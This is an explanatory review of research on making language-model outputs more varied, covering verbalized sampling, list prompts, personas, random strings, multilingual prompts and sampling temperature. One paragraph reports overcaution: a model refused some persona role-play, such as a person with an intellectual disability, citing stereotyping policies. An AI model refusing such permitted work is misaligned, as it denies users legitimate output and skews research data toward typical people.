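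Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The more typical answer may also be clearer or better organized, in which case part of α measures real merit. Zhang and colleagues found that in four more preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 54–62% of the time, but they could not match those pairs on correctness. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of the four, so a preference for typical text there cannot be evidence about human psychology.

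### What a list recovers

Suppose a model has collapsed so far that it always gives the single most probable reply to any prompt. Asked for a joke, it tells the same one every time. If a user asks for five jokes instead, the model gives the same list every time, but the user can pick from it at random and get each joke a fifth of the time. If the model also states a probability for each joke, the user can pick in proportion to those probabilities, and common jokes will come up more often than rare ones, as they do in the base model. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Verbalized Sampling* describes the request as relieving the pressure to produce one typical answer.

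Zhang and colleagues prove that a list with probabilities can reproduce the base model's distribution exactly, whereas a list without them can at best give each answer an equal share. The proof assumes that the stated probabilities are right, which has to be tested by experiment. In their best example, they asked for the names of US states. Averaged over ten runs, the probabilities that Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet gave were close to how often each name appears in a large collection of training text (a KL divergence of 0.12, where 0 means identical). Direct requests kept returning California and Texas.

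State names are an easy case because the answers are few and familiar. Models are less reliable when they state how confident they are in an answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarizes earlier work which found that these figures mostly fall between 80% and 100% and are usually multiples of five. Confidence that an answer is true differs from the probability of giving it, but the rounding suggests that a model's numbers can be habits of phrasing. Nobody can check the probabilities a model gives for short stories, because no reference frequencies exist.

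### Results on poems, stories and jokes

The main experiments used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, and 30 responses per prompt for each method. The table averages the published results over nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes. The diversity scores are mean pairwise distances between embeddings, multiplied by 100. The quality scores come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which graded each text against a rubric. The human ratings run from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

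| Measure | One answer | Plain list | List with probabilities | Step-by-step variant | Multi-turn variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 | 23.2 |
| Poems, quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 | 64.7 | 66.4 |
| Poems, human rating of difference | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 | no data | no data |
| Stories, diversity | 22.3 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 | 36.0 |
| Stories, quality | 59.7 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
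| Stories, human rating of difference | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 | no data | no data |
| Jokes, diversity | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 62.8 |
| Jokes, quality | 84.0 | 83.9 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 81.7 |
| Jokes, human rating of difference | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 | no data | no data |

Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 times the diversity of single requests for stories, 1.9 times for poems and 2.1 times for jokes. Asking for a plain list gave about 60% of that gain for stories, two-thirds for poems and 85% for jokes.

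The human raters broadly agree about jokes, where a plain list scored 2.93 and verbalized sampling 3.01. For stories, they saw almost no benefit from a plain list but a clear benefit from verbalized sampling. Poems fell in between. The sample was small, because for each task one model wrote three texts per method on each of ten topics, giving 30 pairs per method. For eight of the ten topics, only one person judged each pair. The gap between 2.76 and 3.06 for stories could easily depend on which topics the researchers chose.

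Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance, but the published examples suggest real differences in content. For stories that begin "Without a goodbye", requests for a single story kept producing one about a woman named Elara who has vanished from her side of the bed. Verbalized sampling produced stories about a friend's curt email, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a dance.

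### The test across training stages

If post-training causes the collapse and verbalized sampling avoids it, verbalized sampling's diversity advantage over single requests should grow as training proceeds. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the poem task on Tulu-70B, whose developers have released versions from several stages of post-training. The base model's diversity score was 45.4. Single requests scored 20.8 after training on example answers and 10.8 after training on preference data, or 23.8% of the base model's score. Verbalized sampling scored around 30 throughout and kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity after the preference stage.

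So the variety was still in the model, and a different request could bring out much of it. But the results only partly fit the typicality bias explanation. With single requests, variety fell 24.6 points when the model learned from example answers, before it had seen any preference data, and only 10 points afterwards. With verbalized sampling, variety also fell about 15 points at the first stage and did not recover. Preference data may well add to the collapse, but in this model, on this task, most of it happened earlier.

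Verbalized sampling can be combined with other methods. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, and at a given level of quality, verbalized sampling gave more variety than single requests or plain lists. The gains from verbalized sampling and temperature partly add up because the first changes the request and the second changes how the software draws each word. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for putting some of the base model's layers back into the post-trained model, which increased variety in three model families even when the prompt already asked for verbalized sampling.

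### What it costs in quality and accuracy

The effect on quality varied widely between models, which the averages in the table don't show. With the standard verbalized sampling prompt, the quality score for GPT-4.1-mini's stories fell from 50.1 to 43.4, and the score for Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 43.8 to 37.8. The quality of o3's stories did not fall. The score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's poems rose from 60.6 to 69.7, though the same model was also the judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to write five answers, estimate probabilities and keep to a format all at once. Asking for a plain list lowered quality by about as much, so the difficulty seems to come mostly from writing several answers. The multi-turn variant avoided most of the loss for stories and improved the poems.

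They also report that larger models gain 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. This trend rests on two pairs of models, and the larger model did not always gain more. On poems, the standard prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 14.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 6.2, but it raised GPT-4.1's by 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini's by 6.4. With the step-by-step variant, the larger model gained more in both pairs.

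Zhang and colleagues tested accuracy on 300 hard factual questions, each with one correct answer. They scored each reply by its most probable answer, or by its first answer when the method gave no probabilities. Single requests were right 31.0% of the time, plain lists 31.3% and verbalized sampling 32.9%. Step-by-step reasoning helped slightly more than any kind of list. At least one of five answers was right 43.0% of the time with single requests, 43.8% with plain lists and 44.8% with verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling therefore does not make a model's best guess worse. But when the guesses in a list differ, most of them are wrong, so a reader who treats the list as five acceptable options will be misled.

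On questions with many correct answers, the extra variety introduced a few errors. For 40 questions such as "Name a US state", nearly every answer was correct when models were asked for one at a time, compared with 96% of the answers in either kind of list. The researchers also report that the prompt did not make models less safe in their tests.

A reply with five stories takes longer and uses more tokens than a reply with one. This is a drawback for a service that has to respond at once, but less of one for someone who wants 30 stories and has to generate all 30 either way.

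### Do the probabilities matter?

Zhang and colleagues' results on short answers suggest that asking for a list matters more than having the model state probabilities, although they consider the probabilities the key to the improvement. They collected 100 answers to each of the 40 questions and counted what share of the known correct answers appeared. Single requests produced 10%, plain lists 64%, and verbalized sampling, which adds probabilities to the list, 67%. They also had models simulate 600 rolls of a die and measured how far the results were from those of a fair die. The distance was 0.926 with single requests, 0.058 with plain lists and 0.027 with verbalized sampling.

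The difference was larger when they used the output as training data. Small models trained on 1,000 maths problems written through single requests averaged 30.6% on three maths tests, worse than the 32.8% they scored without this training. The models averaged 34.3% when trained on problems from plain lists and 36.1% when trained on problems from verbalized sampling.

Most of these experiments didn't use the probabilities to choose among answers and counted every answer in the list equally, so the proof's argument for picking in proportion to the probabilities doesn't apply to them. If asking for probabilities helps here, it must be by changing which answers the model writes. The wording of the request hardly mattered, since prompts that asked for a "percentage" or a "confidence" also increased variety. The published prompt also includes an instruction to sample at random, which may account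 for some of the increase.

One experiment did use the stated probabilities. Models played people being asked to donate to a charity, and at each turn the software picked one of several candidate replies. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of simulated and real donations, where 0 means a match. The distance was 0.390 for single requests and 0.287 for plain lists. With verbalized sampling, it was 0.246 when the software picked replies according to their stated probabilities and 0.198 when it ignored the probabilities and picked at random. These last two versions also differed in who set the number of candidates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the probabilities, but it gives no sign that using them helped.

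Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by running their "list everything" prompt with and without a request for probabilities on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. For questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week, the table shows the share of that set found in 50 answers. For open-ended questions, it shows diversity coverage for 200 answers.

| Where the request stood | Model | Fixed answers, plain list | Fixed answers, with probabilities | Open questions, plain list | Open questions, with probabilities |
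|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | GPT-4o | 89.8% | 84.3% | 24.8% | 19.6% |
| User's message | Llama 3.1 8B | 88.6% | 89.8% | 26.1% | 23.8% |
| Standing instruction | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 68.6% | 16.9% | 17.5% |
| Standing instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 79.2% | 24.6% | 25.5% |

When the request was in the user's message, adding probabilities made GPT-4o clearly worse, while Llama did about as well on fixed answers and slightly worse on open ones. Probabilities helped a little when the request was in the system prompt, where Zhang and colleagues put theirs. But for GPT-4o, every system prompt result was well below the result for a plain list requested in the user's message, so the placement of the request mattered more than the probabilities. Liu and colleagues left verbalized sampling out of their main experiments for this reason. They tested only two models, both from 2024, and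 used lists without a fixed length, so their test does not rule out an advantage for lists of five stories.

Plain lists also did well in a larger comparison on 2026 models. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and several open models, with tasks in everyday chat, fiction and image prompts. They left out any response whose quality fell below 95% of the average for responses requested one at a time, and measured the variety of the rest with the Vendi score. Plain lists often beat every earlier method they tried, including verbalized sampling.

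Plain lists sometimes beat verbalized sampling by a wide margin. Geng and colleagues compared each with a new method of their own on chat requests with Opus 4.8. The new method needed about 55 responses to cover as many kinds of answer as 256 responses from plain lists, but only about 12 to cover as many as 256 from verbalized sampling.

They suggest two reasons why their result differs from the 2025 one. They tuned the number of answers per list, and they collected up to 512 responses per prompt, where earlier studies had collected roughly 8 to 32. Both reasons are plausible, because a plain list does worse when its length is badly chosen, and a method that does well in the first 30 answers may produce few new ones by the 300th. The evidence for asking for several answers at once is strong, but the evidence for adding probabilities is mixed. Probabilities may help with a few poems or stories,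 but they seem to add nothing to long lists of short answers, and with some models they do harm.

### If the reader takes only the first answer

All these scores cover the whole list, but many people will read only the first answer. The model has no earlier answers to differ from when it writes that one, so the conditions are nearly the same as if it had been asked for only one. Most of the variety comes from the later answers, so a reader who skips them loses most of the benefit.

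The loss is greater across a population. Suppose a collapsed model gives everyone the same list of five jokes. If everyone takes the first, any two people get the same joke. If each person picks at random, with every joke equally likely, two people match 20% of the time. If the model states probabilities of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% and people pick according to those, two people match 32.5% of the time (0.5² + 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.1² + 0.05²). Picking by the stated probabilities makes people's choices more alike than picking evenly, though it may better reflect how common each joke really is.

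Asking the model to pick at random from its own list works less well than using a random number generator. When Geng and colleagues had Opus 4.8 choose among options it had listed, it picked those in the middle of the list more often, and its chat answers were about half as varied as when a random number generator made the choice (a Vendi score of 5.3 against 10.6).

Different users get different lists only because the model picks words partly at random. When Geng and colleagues turned that randomness off, the variety they got from list methods fell sharply. Lists also did worse on fiction than on chat, because few full stories fit in one reply.

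Their own method, Gacha Decoding, named after vending machines that dispense a random toy, is meant to fix both problems. The model first lists the decisions that will shape the answer, such as a story's setting, main character and point of view, without making them. It then lists options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one. The model lists options for the second decision based on that pick, and so on. Finally, the model drafts several complete plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the story.

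Six decisions with five options each would give 15,625 possible combinations, though no list would be longer than five. Each pick also leads to options that would not have appeared otherwise. A story set in ancient Rome, for example, can be about a conspiracy in the senate. When Geng and colleagues had Opus 4.8 list complete plans instead of options for each decision, and picked one plan at random, the Vendi score for fiction fell from 10.1 to 8.2. With 256 responses per chat request, Opus 4.8 produced 7.1 times as much variety using the full method as it did with single requests. The method still worked with the randomness in word choice switched off.

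These comparisons count only finished answers. Before writing each story, the model also has to plan it and list new options for each decision, so a method that needs a fifth as many stories as a plain list still takes more than a fifth of the computation. The method also needs software to supply random numbers between steps, although a person can do a short version by hand with a chat window and a die.

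## Varying the prompt from one request to the next

A model that always gives the same answer to one prompt may still give different answers to different prompts. Adding something new to each request, such as a random word or a character to write as, makes two requests less likely to produce the same answer. Gacha Decoding works this way too, because each random pick changes the text the model continues.

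The benefit depends on how many different additions there are and how much each one changes the answer. Suppose software adds one of ten personas (described characters that the model writes as) to each user's request at random, and the model always writes the same plot for a given persona. If all ten plots differ, two users get the same plot 10% of the time. If four of the personas lead to the same plot, this rises to 22% (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²). If every user instead copies the same persona from a website, they all get the same plot.

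### Story plots from ten personas

Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, tested whether the convergence in Doshi and Hauser's experiment came from using the same prompt for every writer's ideas. They had OpenAI's o1-preview suggest ways people can differ, and ended up with 14 categories, including cultural background, thinking style and hobbies. The model then combined randomly chosen traits into ten personas. Amina, for example, is a Middle Eastern art collector who loves historical fiction, and Carlos is an impulsive Caribbean musician who loves comedy. GPT-4o wrote a list of three-sentence plots in the style of each persona, all about an adventure on another planet, and the researchers kept 30 per persona. For comparison, they sent Doshi and Hauser's prompt to GPT-4 30 times.

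The plots from the single prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.910. Plots by the same persona averaged 0.874, and plots by different personas averaged 0.829. Carlos's plots stood out most from the others. In one, a man and his robot crash on a planet made of jelly and have to make friends with gummy bears.

Differences between personas cannot explain the whole drop in similarity from 91.0 to 82.9. Plots within a single persona's list were already 3.6 points less similar than plots from the single prompt, which is 44% of the total drop. A different model wrote the persona plots, in lists and with instructions not to repeat earlier plots. Wan and Kalman also raised the temperature from 0.7 to 0.9 because early lists contained near-duplicates. A fairer comparison would have GPT-4o write the same lists with the same settings but no persona.

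They report a t value of 119.9 for the difference between 87.4 and 82.9, which would practically rule out chance. But that figure treats 44,850 pairs as independent when they come from only 300 plots and ten personas. Even if the pairs were independent, the usual formula would give only about 89 from the published averages and spreads. For all ten personas, plots by the same persona resembled each other more than they resembled the other personas' plots. This is more informative than the t value, although ten lists written without personas might also each have had their own style.

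Some of the variety is also superficial. Wan and Kalman published two sample plots for each persona. An archaeologist finds traces of a lost or hidden civilization in one plot each for Amina, Liam (a European science fiction fan), Sofia (a Latin American who loves magical realism) and Elena (a North American who loves graphic novels). The planets and names differ, but a reader would recognize the same story.

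### What happened when people used the plots

In the second part of the study, Wan and Kalman randomly assigned 100 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story without AI, with the option of seeing one plot, or with the option of seeing up to five. Software drew the plots at random from the pool of 300. Three people in the group without AI said they had used it, and excluding them left groups of 32, 33 and 32 writers.

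The stories' average similarity to the rest of their group was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with one plot and 90.2 with up to five. Neither AI group differed statistically significantly from the group without AI (p = 0.30 and p = 0.46). In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, similarity had risen by 0.87 and 0.72 points.

Wan and Kalman also suggest that the persona plots may have made people's stories more varied than stories written without AI. In a model of all story pairs that accounted for each story appearing in many pairs, similarity was 1.07 points lower in the one-plot group than in the group without AI (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 1.97). The difference for the five-plot group was smaller and not significant. But when Wan and Kalman gave each story a single score, the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.10), so the evidence for extra variety depends on the analysis used.

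The evidence that the persona plots prevented convergence is somewhat better. The published figures imply a 95% interval of about −1.4 to +0.4 for the one-plot group's difference, which excludes Doshi and Hauser's increase of 0.87. The five-plot interval, about −1.3 to +0.6, only just excludes their increase of 0.72. However, the two experiments had different writers, and Doshi and Hauser's also included stories set at sea and in the jungle. Nobody in the new experiment received plots from the single prompt, so something other than the personas could explain the difference between the two results.

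Wan and Kalman call this part of their study underpowered. It had a 55% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed, and they estimate that about 165 writers would raise that chance to 80%. But the observed effect is uncertain, so 165 may be too few.

A convincing replication would need at least four groups: no AI, plots from the single prompt, plots from lists without personas, and plots from lists with personas. All the plots should come from the same model at the same temperature, and using several sets of personas would show whether the result depends on one unusual character like Carlos. Given the spread of scores Wan and Kalman observed, each group would need about 75 writers, or 300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.87-point difference between two groups. Independent raters should also judge the stories, because Wan and Kalman did not test whether persona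 plots improve individual stories as much as Doshi and Hauser's plots did.

### When personas fail

Personas can also make ideas more alike. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues reanalysed business ideas that GPT-4 had produced for a study by Boussioux and colleagues. In all four comparisons, ideas written with random personas were more similar to each other than those written without them. In one comparison, average similarity rose from 0.465 to 0.560, while people's ideas scored 0.254. Expert personas made little difference.

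In their own experiment, Terwiesch and colleagues asked GPT-4o for products that college students might buy. Random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, did make the ideas more varied, and so did random design constraints, such as a rule that the product must fold flat to fit in an envelope. The personas may have helped because a student who works night shifts has particular needs that suggest particular products, whereas a general personality may affect only the tone.

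Personas don't seem to need long descriptions. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) found that personas increased lexical diversity, especially in larger models, but that detailed personas did hardly better than brief ones. A large set of short personas is also easy to make. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) combined five personality traits, each with two possible values, into 32 profiles. Personas invented by a model may themselves be repetitive, and *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) uses a sampling algorithm meant to cover the range of possible personas evenly.

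Personas based on demographic groups can bring out stereotypes. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) counted the words that set models' descriptions of one group apart from those of others. Prompts that suggested the group through a name, or that used an interview format, produced the fewest such words, and the descriptions also varied more in meaning. A user who wants different perspectives may therefore do better to interview a named character than to tell the model which ethnic group it belongs to.

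Some models refuse to play certain personas. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), the model HER-32B sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotyping. Models also rejected combinations they treated as contradictory, such as a neurotic and disagreeable accountant. Discarding these refusals skews the remaining set toward typical people.

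### Random words and strings

Adding a random word to a prompt takes less work than writing a persona. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) reports that one random word or sentence in the prompt made models' output more varied. Adding more words, or using a sentence instead of a word, did not increase the variety significantly further.

Text added to a prompt probably has to be relevant to the task to make the output much more varied. When Terwiesch and colleagues added a random Shakespeare sonnet, the product ideas became only slightly more varied, and the gain was much smaller than with personas or constraints. Unlike the envelope rule, which excludes most desk lamps, a sonnet has little to do with the product. Irrelevant words can also make an answer less useful if they influence it. For example, adding the random word "harbour" to a request for a toy may produce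 a boat when the person asking has no use for one.

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) avoids this problem by using random characters only to make choices. The model writes a random string, then calculates its answer from the string. To flip a coin, it might write "k7Q", add up the characters' standard computer codes (107 + 55 + 81 = 243) and answer tails because the sum is odd. A habit of saying "heads" has no direct effect on whether the sum is odd or even.

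Misaki and Akiba told GPT-4o to answer heads 30% of the time and tails 70%. With an ordinary prompt, its answers diverged from the target by 0.117, exactly the score it would have received for always answering tails. The random string reduced the divergence to 0.010, compared with 0.002 for a random number generator.

They also tested the method on NoveltyBench with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Eight answers to each of the benchmark's hand-picked requests included an average of 4.70 different kinds of answer when the prompt simply asked for variety, and 6.19 with the random string. On requests from real chat users, the average rose from 3.39 to 5.25. The utility score, which also counts quality, rose in both tests. On the hand-picked requests, raising the temperature to 1.0 gave fewer kinds than the string did (5.57) but a slightly higher utility score (6.03 against 5.92).

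For creative requests, DeepSeek-R1 tended to create a template and fill it in using parts of the string. This resembles Gacha Decoding, except that the model has to produce the randomness and do the arithmetic itself. Misaki and Akiba report that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the calculation wrong. Larger models can also fail, for example by using only the first character when their strings often start with the same one. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades of blue in 100 answers to a plain prompt but 16 with the random string.

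Software can supply the string instead. Misaki and Akiba found that supplying a new string with each request also helped, though less than the model's own string when the options had unequal probabilities. Geng and colleagues also wrote a prompt for supplied strings, instructing the model to use the string unchanged. Software can still vary the string between requests when the randomness in word choice is off, while the model would write the same one every time.

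### Asking in several languages

Models draw on somewhat different knowledge in different languages. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) made use of this in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, asking each question in English, Chinese and Japanese and translating the answers back into English. Each prompt told the model that it was an assistant who spoke that language. A fuller version also gave the assistant a name, a birthplace and a favourite food.

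Some questions asked whether the model agreed with a disputed social rule and offered four reasons to choose from. Others asked for the names of people in a profession. The table shows the variety in the chosen reasons and in the nationality, ethnicity and region of the named people. Scores run from 0 (no variety) to 1 (maximum variety).

| Prompts | GPT-4o, reasons | GPT-4o, people | Llama 3.1 8B, reasons | Llama 3.1 8B, people |
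|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, reworded three times | 0.079 | 0.315 | 0.094 | 0.325 |
| The same with a high temperature | 0.161 | 0.344 | 0.236 | no data |
| Random personas without cultural details | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.143 | 0.334 |
| Short cultural cue, in English | 0.191 | 0.360 | 0.257 | 0.380 |
| Short cultural cue, in the matching language | 0.249 | 0.415 | 0.555 | 0.427 |
| Full cultural cues, in English | 0.280 | 0.378 | 0.164 | 0.382 |
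| Full cultural cues, in the matching language | 0.300 | 0.387 | 0.471 | 0.388 |

Translation alone did not increase variety in Wang and colleagues' preliminary tests, and with full cues the matching language added little for GPT-4o. It more clearly improved the accuracy of names. People checked 105 Chinese names from each method to see whether someone with that name worked in the profession. With the short cue, 92 names were valid when the prompt was in Chinese and 77 when it was in English. With full cues, 97 and 85 were valid, respectively. On a set of school maths problems, however, multilingual prompting lowered accuracy by about 5% for GPT-4o and the larger Llama model.

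These scores measure only variety, so they do not show that the Chinese answers match what Chinese people think.

### Working in steps and avoiding earlier answers

*Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) was an early comparison of 35 prompting strategies on GPT-4, using the same task of inventing products for students. Ideas from a basic prompt had an average similarity to one another of 0.377, compared with 0.243 for ideas from business students. Telling the model that it was Steve Jobs (0.368), offering it a tip (0.374) or threatening to turn it off (0.375) barely reduced the similarity. Including a Harvard Business Review article on brainstorming raised it slightly, to 0.387.

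The best prompt, which scored 0.255, had the model work in steps, first listing 100 short titles, then revising them to be bolder and more different from each other, and finally writing the descriptions. But it was run on a newer version of GPT-4 than the basic prompt, which scored 0.377. Terwiesch and colleagues later got a score of 0.244 from a basic prompt on a still newer version, so much of the apparent gain may have come from the change of model.

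A longer test used the same version for both prompts. Meincke and colleagues estimated from how often ideas recurred that the basic prompt could produce about 3,700 different ideas and the step-by-step prompt about 4,700. The advantage disappeared after about 750 ideas. The researchers left out the roughly 15% of runs in which the model skipped the revision, so the average user would gain less. In the 2026 follow-up, working in steps improved only modestly on GPT-4o's ordinary ideas.

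Terwiesch and colleagues also requested each idea in a separate session, and variety fell sharply. To stay varied, separate requests need either different content or some information about what to avoid. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) compared several ways of supplying one or the other in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write eight-sentence stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, in sets of 150.

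The method that used the fewest extra tokens was to add a sentence asking for a response that would stand out from others the model might give. This increased the mean pairwise distance by 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the model, and token use by about 10%. Zhang and colleagues had found little benefit from telling older models to be unique. Newer models may follow such instructions better, or it may help to say what the answer should differ from.

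Planning worked much better. Ibrahim and colleagues asked the model once for five broad directions for the task, then assigned 30 of the 150 requests to each direction. Together with the extra sentence, this increased the distance by 0.17 for GPT-5.4, 0.25 for Claude and 0.13 for Gemini. Showing the model its own first answer and one or two others, and asking for something different, gave similar gains for GPT-5.4 and Gemini and a smaller one for Claude (0.21). But that method requires generating every set twice, and for GPT-5.4 it used 3.7 times as many tokens as plain requests, compared with 1.6 times for planning.

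When every request included the same three earlier answers to avoid, the responses covered fewer kinds of idea than with planning. If every request rules out a lighthouse, for example, the responses may all use the next most obvious setting. Planning could have a similar weakness across users, because a model may generate the same five directions for everyone.

Automatic quality scores rose with the extra sentence, but no people rated the results. The score for slogans also rewarded phrases that did not recur elsewhere, so it partly measured variety. But the improvement remained when Ibrahim and colleagues left the slogans out.

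### Removing the chat formatting

People who run a model themselves can also change the markers that chat software puts around each request. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, sent requests to five small open models with and without these markers. Removing them increased variety in 41 of 45 comparisons and, on one set of story openings, doubled the mean pairwise distance between Llama 3 8B's continuations, from 0.19 to 0.38. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", helped less than removing them.

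In a test with a small Llama model, removing the template made stories vary much more than asking for creativity within it. The distance between stories rose from 0.329 to 0.477 without the template, but only to 0.343 with the request for creativity.

To measure the downside of using the template, Yun and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on a public set of example answers, once with the template and once without it. They also tested the template-trained model on requests without the template.

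| Test | Template in training and use | Template removed only in use | No template in training or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, mean pairwise distance | 0.425 | 0.551 | 0.526 |
| Travel suggestions, variety of places (entropy) | 4.21 | 3.54 | 4.71 |
| School maths problems, correct | 39.4% | 23.9% | 43.6% |
| Following exact instructions | 30.9% | 16.5% | 31.4% |
| Programming problems, correct | 16.5% | 30.5% | 12.8% |
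| Short factual questions, correct | 3.5% | 8.9% | 8.5% |

Removing the template only when the model was used, and not during training, made the stories more varied. But the model also gave over a third fewer correct maths answers, and its score for following instructions fell by nearly half. The model trained without a template had neither loss, so the mismatch between training and use probably caused them. Programming scores rose without the template, and Yun and colleagues suggest that this is because programming problems already have enough structure.

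Yun and colleagues also measured answer quality with AlpacaEval, a test of 805 general requests. The model trained with the template had a higher win rate with it in the requests than without it, although in both cases a reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers to each request. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from answers that don't do what was asked. Removing the template is worth trying for stories if someone will read and sort them, but it is a poor choice for work that has to follow precise instructions. Most chat services add the template automatically, so their users cannot remove it.

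## Changing how the model picks its words

Developers who reach a model through a programming interface, and people who run one on their own computer, can sometimes change how the software draws each word. The main setting is temperature. If the model gives word i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the software uses

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. Suppose a model choosing a story's setting gives "lighthouse" a probability of 0.90, "harbour" 0.08 and "bakery" 0.02. At T = 2 the exponent is one half, so the software takes the square roots (0.949, 0.283 and 0.141) and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. Two stories would then share a setting 53% of the time instead of 82%. Below T = 1 the most likely word becomes even more likely, and near 0 the software picks it every time.

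A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, though, and most of them make no sense at any given point. Suppose the last 0.02 belongs to 10,000 nonsensical tokens instead of "bakery", so each has a probability of 0.000002. Each one would still be very unlikely at a higher temperature, but together they would get 15% of the draws at T = 1.2, 59% at T = 1.5 and 92% at T = 2.

A cut-off removes improbable words before the model draws one. Top-k keeps the k most probable words. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top words whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every word that is at least a given fraction as probable as the top word. With min-p at 0.1 and the top word at 0.90, a word needs a probability of at least 0.09, so min-p removes "harbour", which is slightly below that.

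| Setting | Lighthouse | Harbour | Bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | removed |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.08 | removed |
| Min-p 0.1, then temperature 2 | 1.00 | removed | removed |
| Temperature 2, then min-p 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The last two rows show that the order of the steps matters. If the temperature comes first, the min-p threshold drops to 0.069 and all three words pass. A cut-off by itself always makes the next word less varied, because it only removes options. It can add variety only by making a higher temperature usable.

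### New words, same idea

Even when text generated at a high temperature is coherent, it often tells the same story in different words. Many word choices in a story are between near-synonyms, such as "climbed", "mounted" and "ascended", and these vary easily because the model spreads its probability fairly evenly over them. Only a few words decide the plot, and for those a post-trained model can give one option almost all the probability. If "lighthouse" has a probability of 0.999 and a single alternative has the rest, doubling the temperature only lowers it to 0.97. Even if the software draws "harbour" instead, the model may well add a lighthouse later in the story.

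The software also draws each answer independently of the others. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason why pressing "regenerate" ten times produces ten different texts that often share one idea. It would also explain why the full range of temperatures made so little difference to GPT-4o's creative answers in the tests by Jain and colleagues. Adjusting the temperature can still help. DeepSeek-R1 gained more from it in Misaki and Akiba's tests, and the gains from temperature partly add to those from verbalized sampling.

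### Book reviews and code

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared model output at different settings with human writing. They took 742 books with ten Goodreads reviews each and had five models from 2023 and early 2024 write up to ten reviews of each book. Temperature ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and top-p from 0.90 to 1.00 (no cut-off). A classifier then labelled every review as positive or negative.

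Human reviews had an average score above 0.95 for 2.8% of the books, meaning that all ten reviews were positive. The share was 82.1% for reviews by Llama 2's chat version and 100% for those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Raising the temperature and top-p narrowed the gap, but most of it remained. When Wu and colleagues told Llama 2 to write as one of ten named people, at a temperature of 1.2, the share of books with only positive reviews fell from 82.1% to 58.1%. For GPT-4, it fell only to 97.6%.

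Higher temperatures soon led to gibberish. Wu and colleagues accepted a review only if its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, was 20 or lower. At a temperature of 1.5 with no top-p cut-off, 51% of Llama 2's reviews passed. A top-p of 0.90 raised that to 99%. The cut-off kept the text readable, but it didn't bring the range of opinion close to that of the human reviews. The filter may hide some of the variety, because an unusual but sensible review is also improbable.

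They also tried concentrating the randomness at the start of each review, where it might change the direction of the whole text. The temperature began at 10 and fell steadily to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens. This did not make the reviews' topics more varied.

For the test on code, Wu and colleagues collected at least 20 correct solutions to each of 100 easy contest problems from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. A plagiarism detector found no overlap between human solutions to the same problem but a great deal between the models' solutions, which also used fewer different algorithms. Changing the temperature and top-p did not close this gap either. But the models' attempts were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human attempt, and their programs ran faster and used less memory. Someone who only needs a working program therefore has little reason to raise the temperature.

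### Good words in the wrong places

Newer models have the same problem. When Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for a random city, it repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile". Their paper, *Sampling More, Getting Less*, covers 14 models and attributes the problem to poor calibration. Calibration here means how a model ranks and weights valid next words (those that can still lead to an acceptable answer) against invalid ones.

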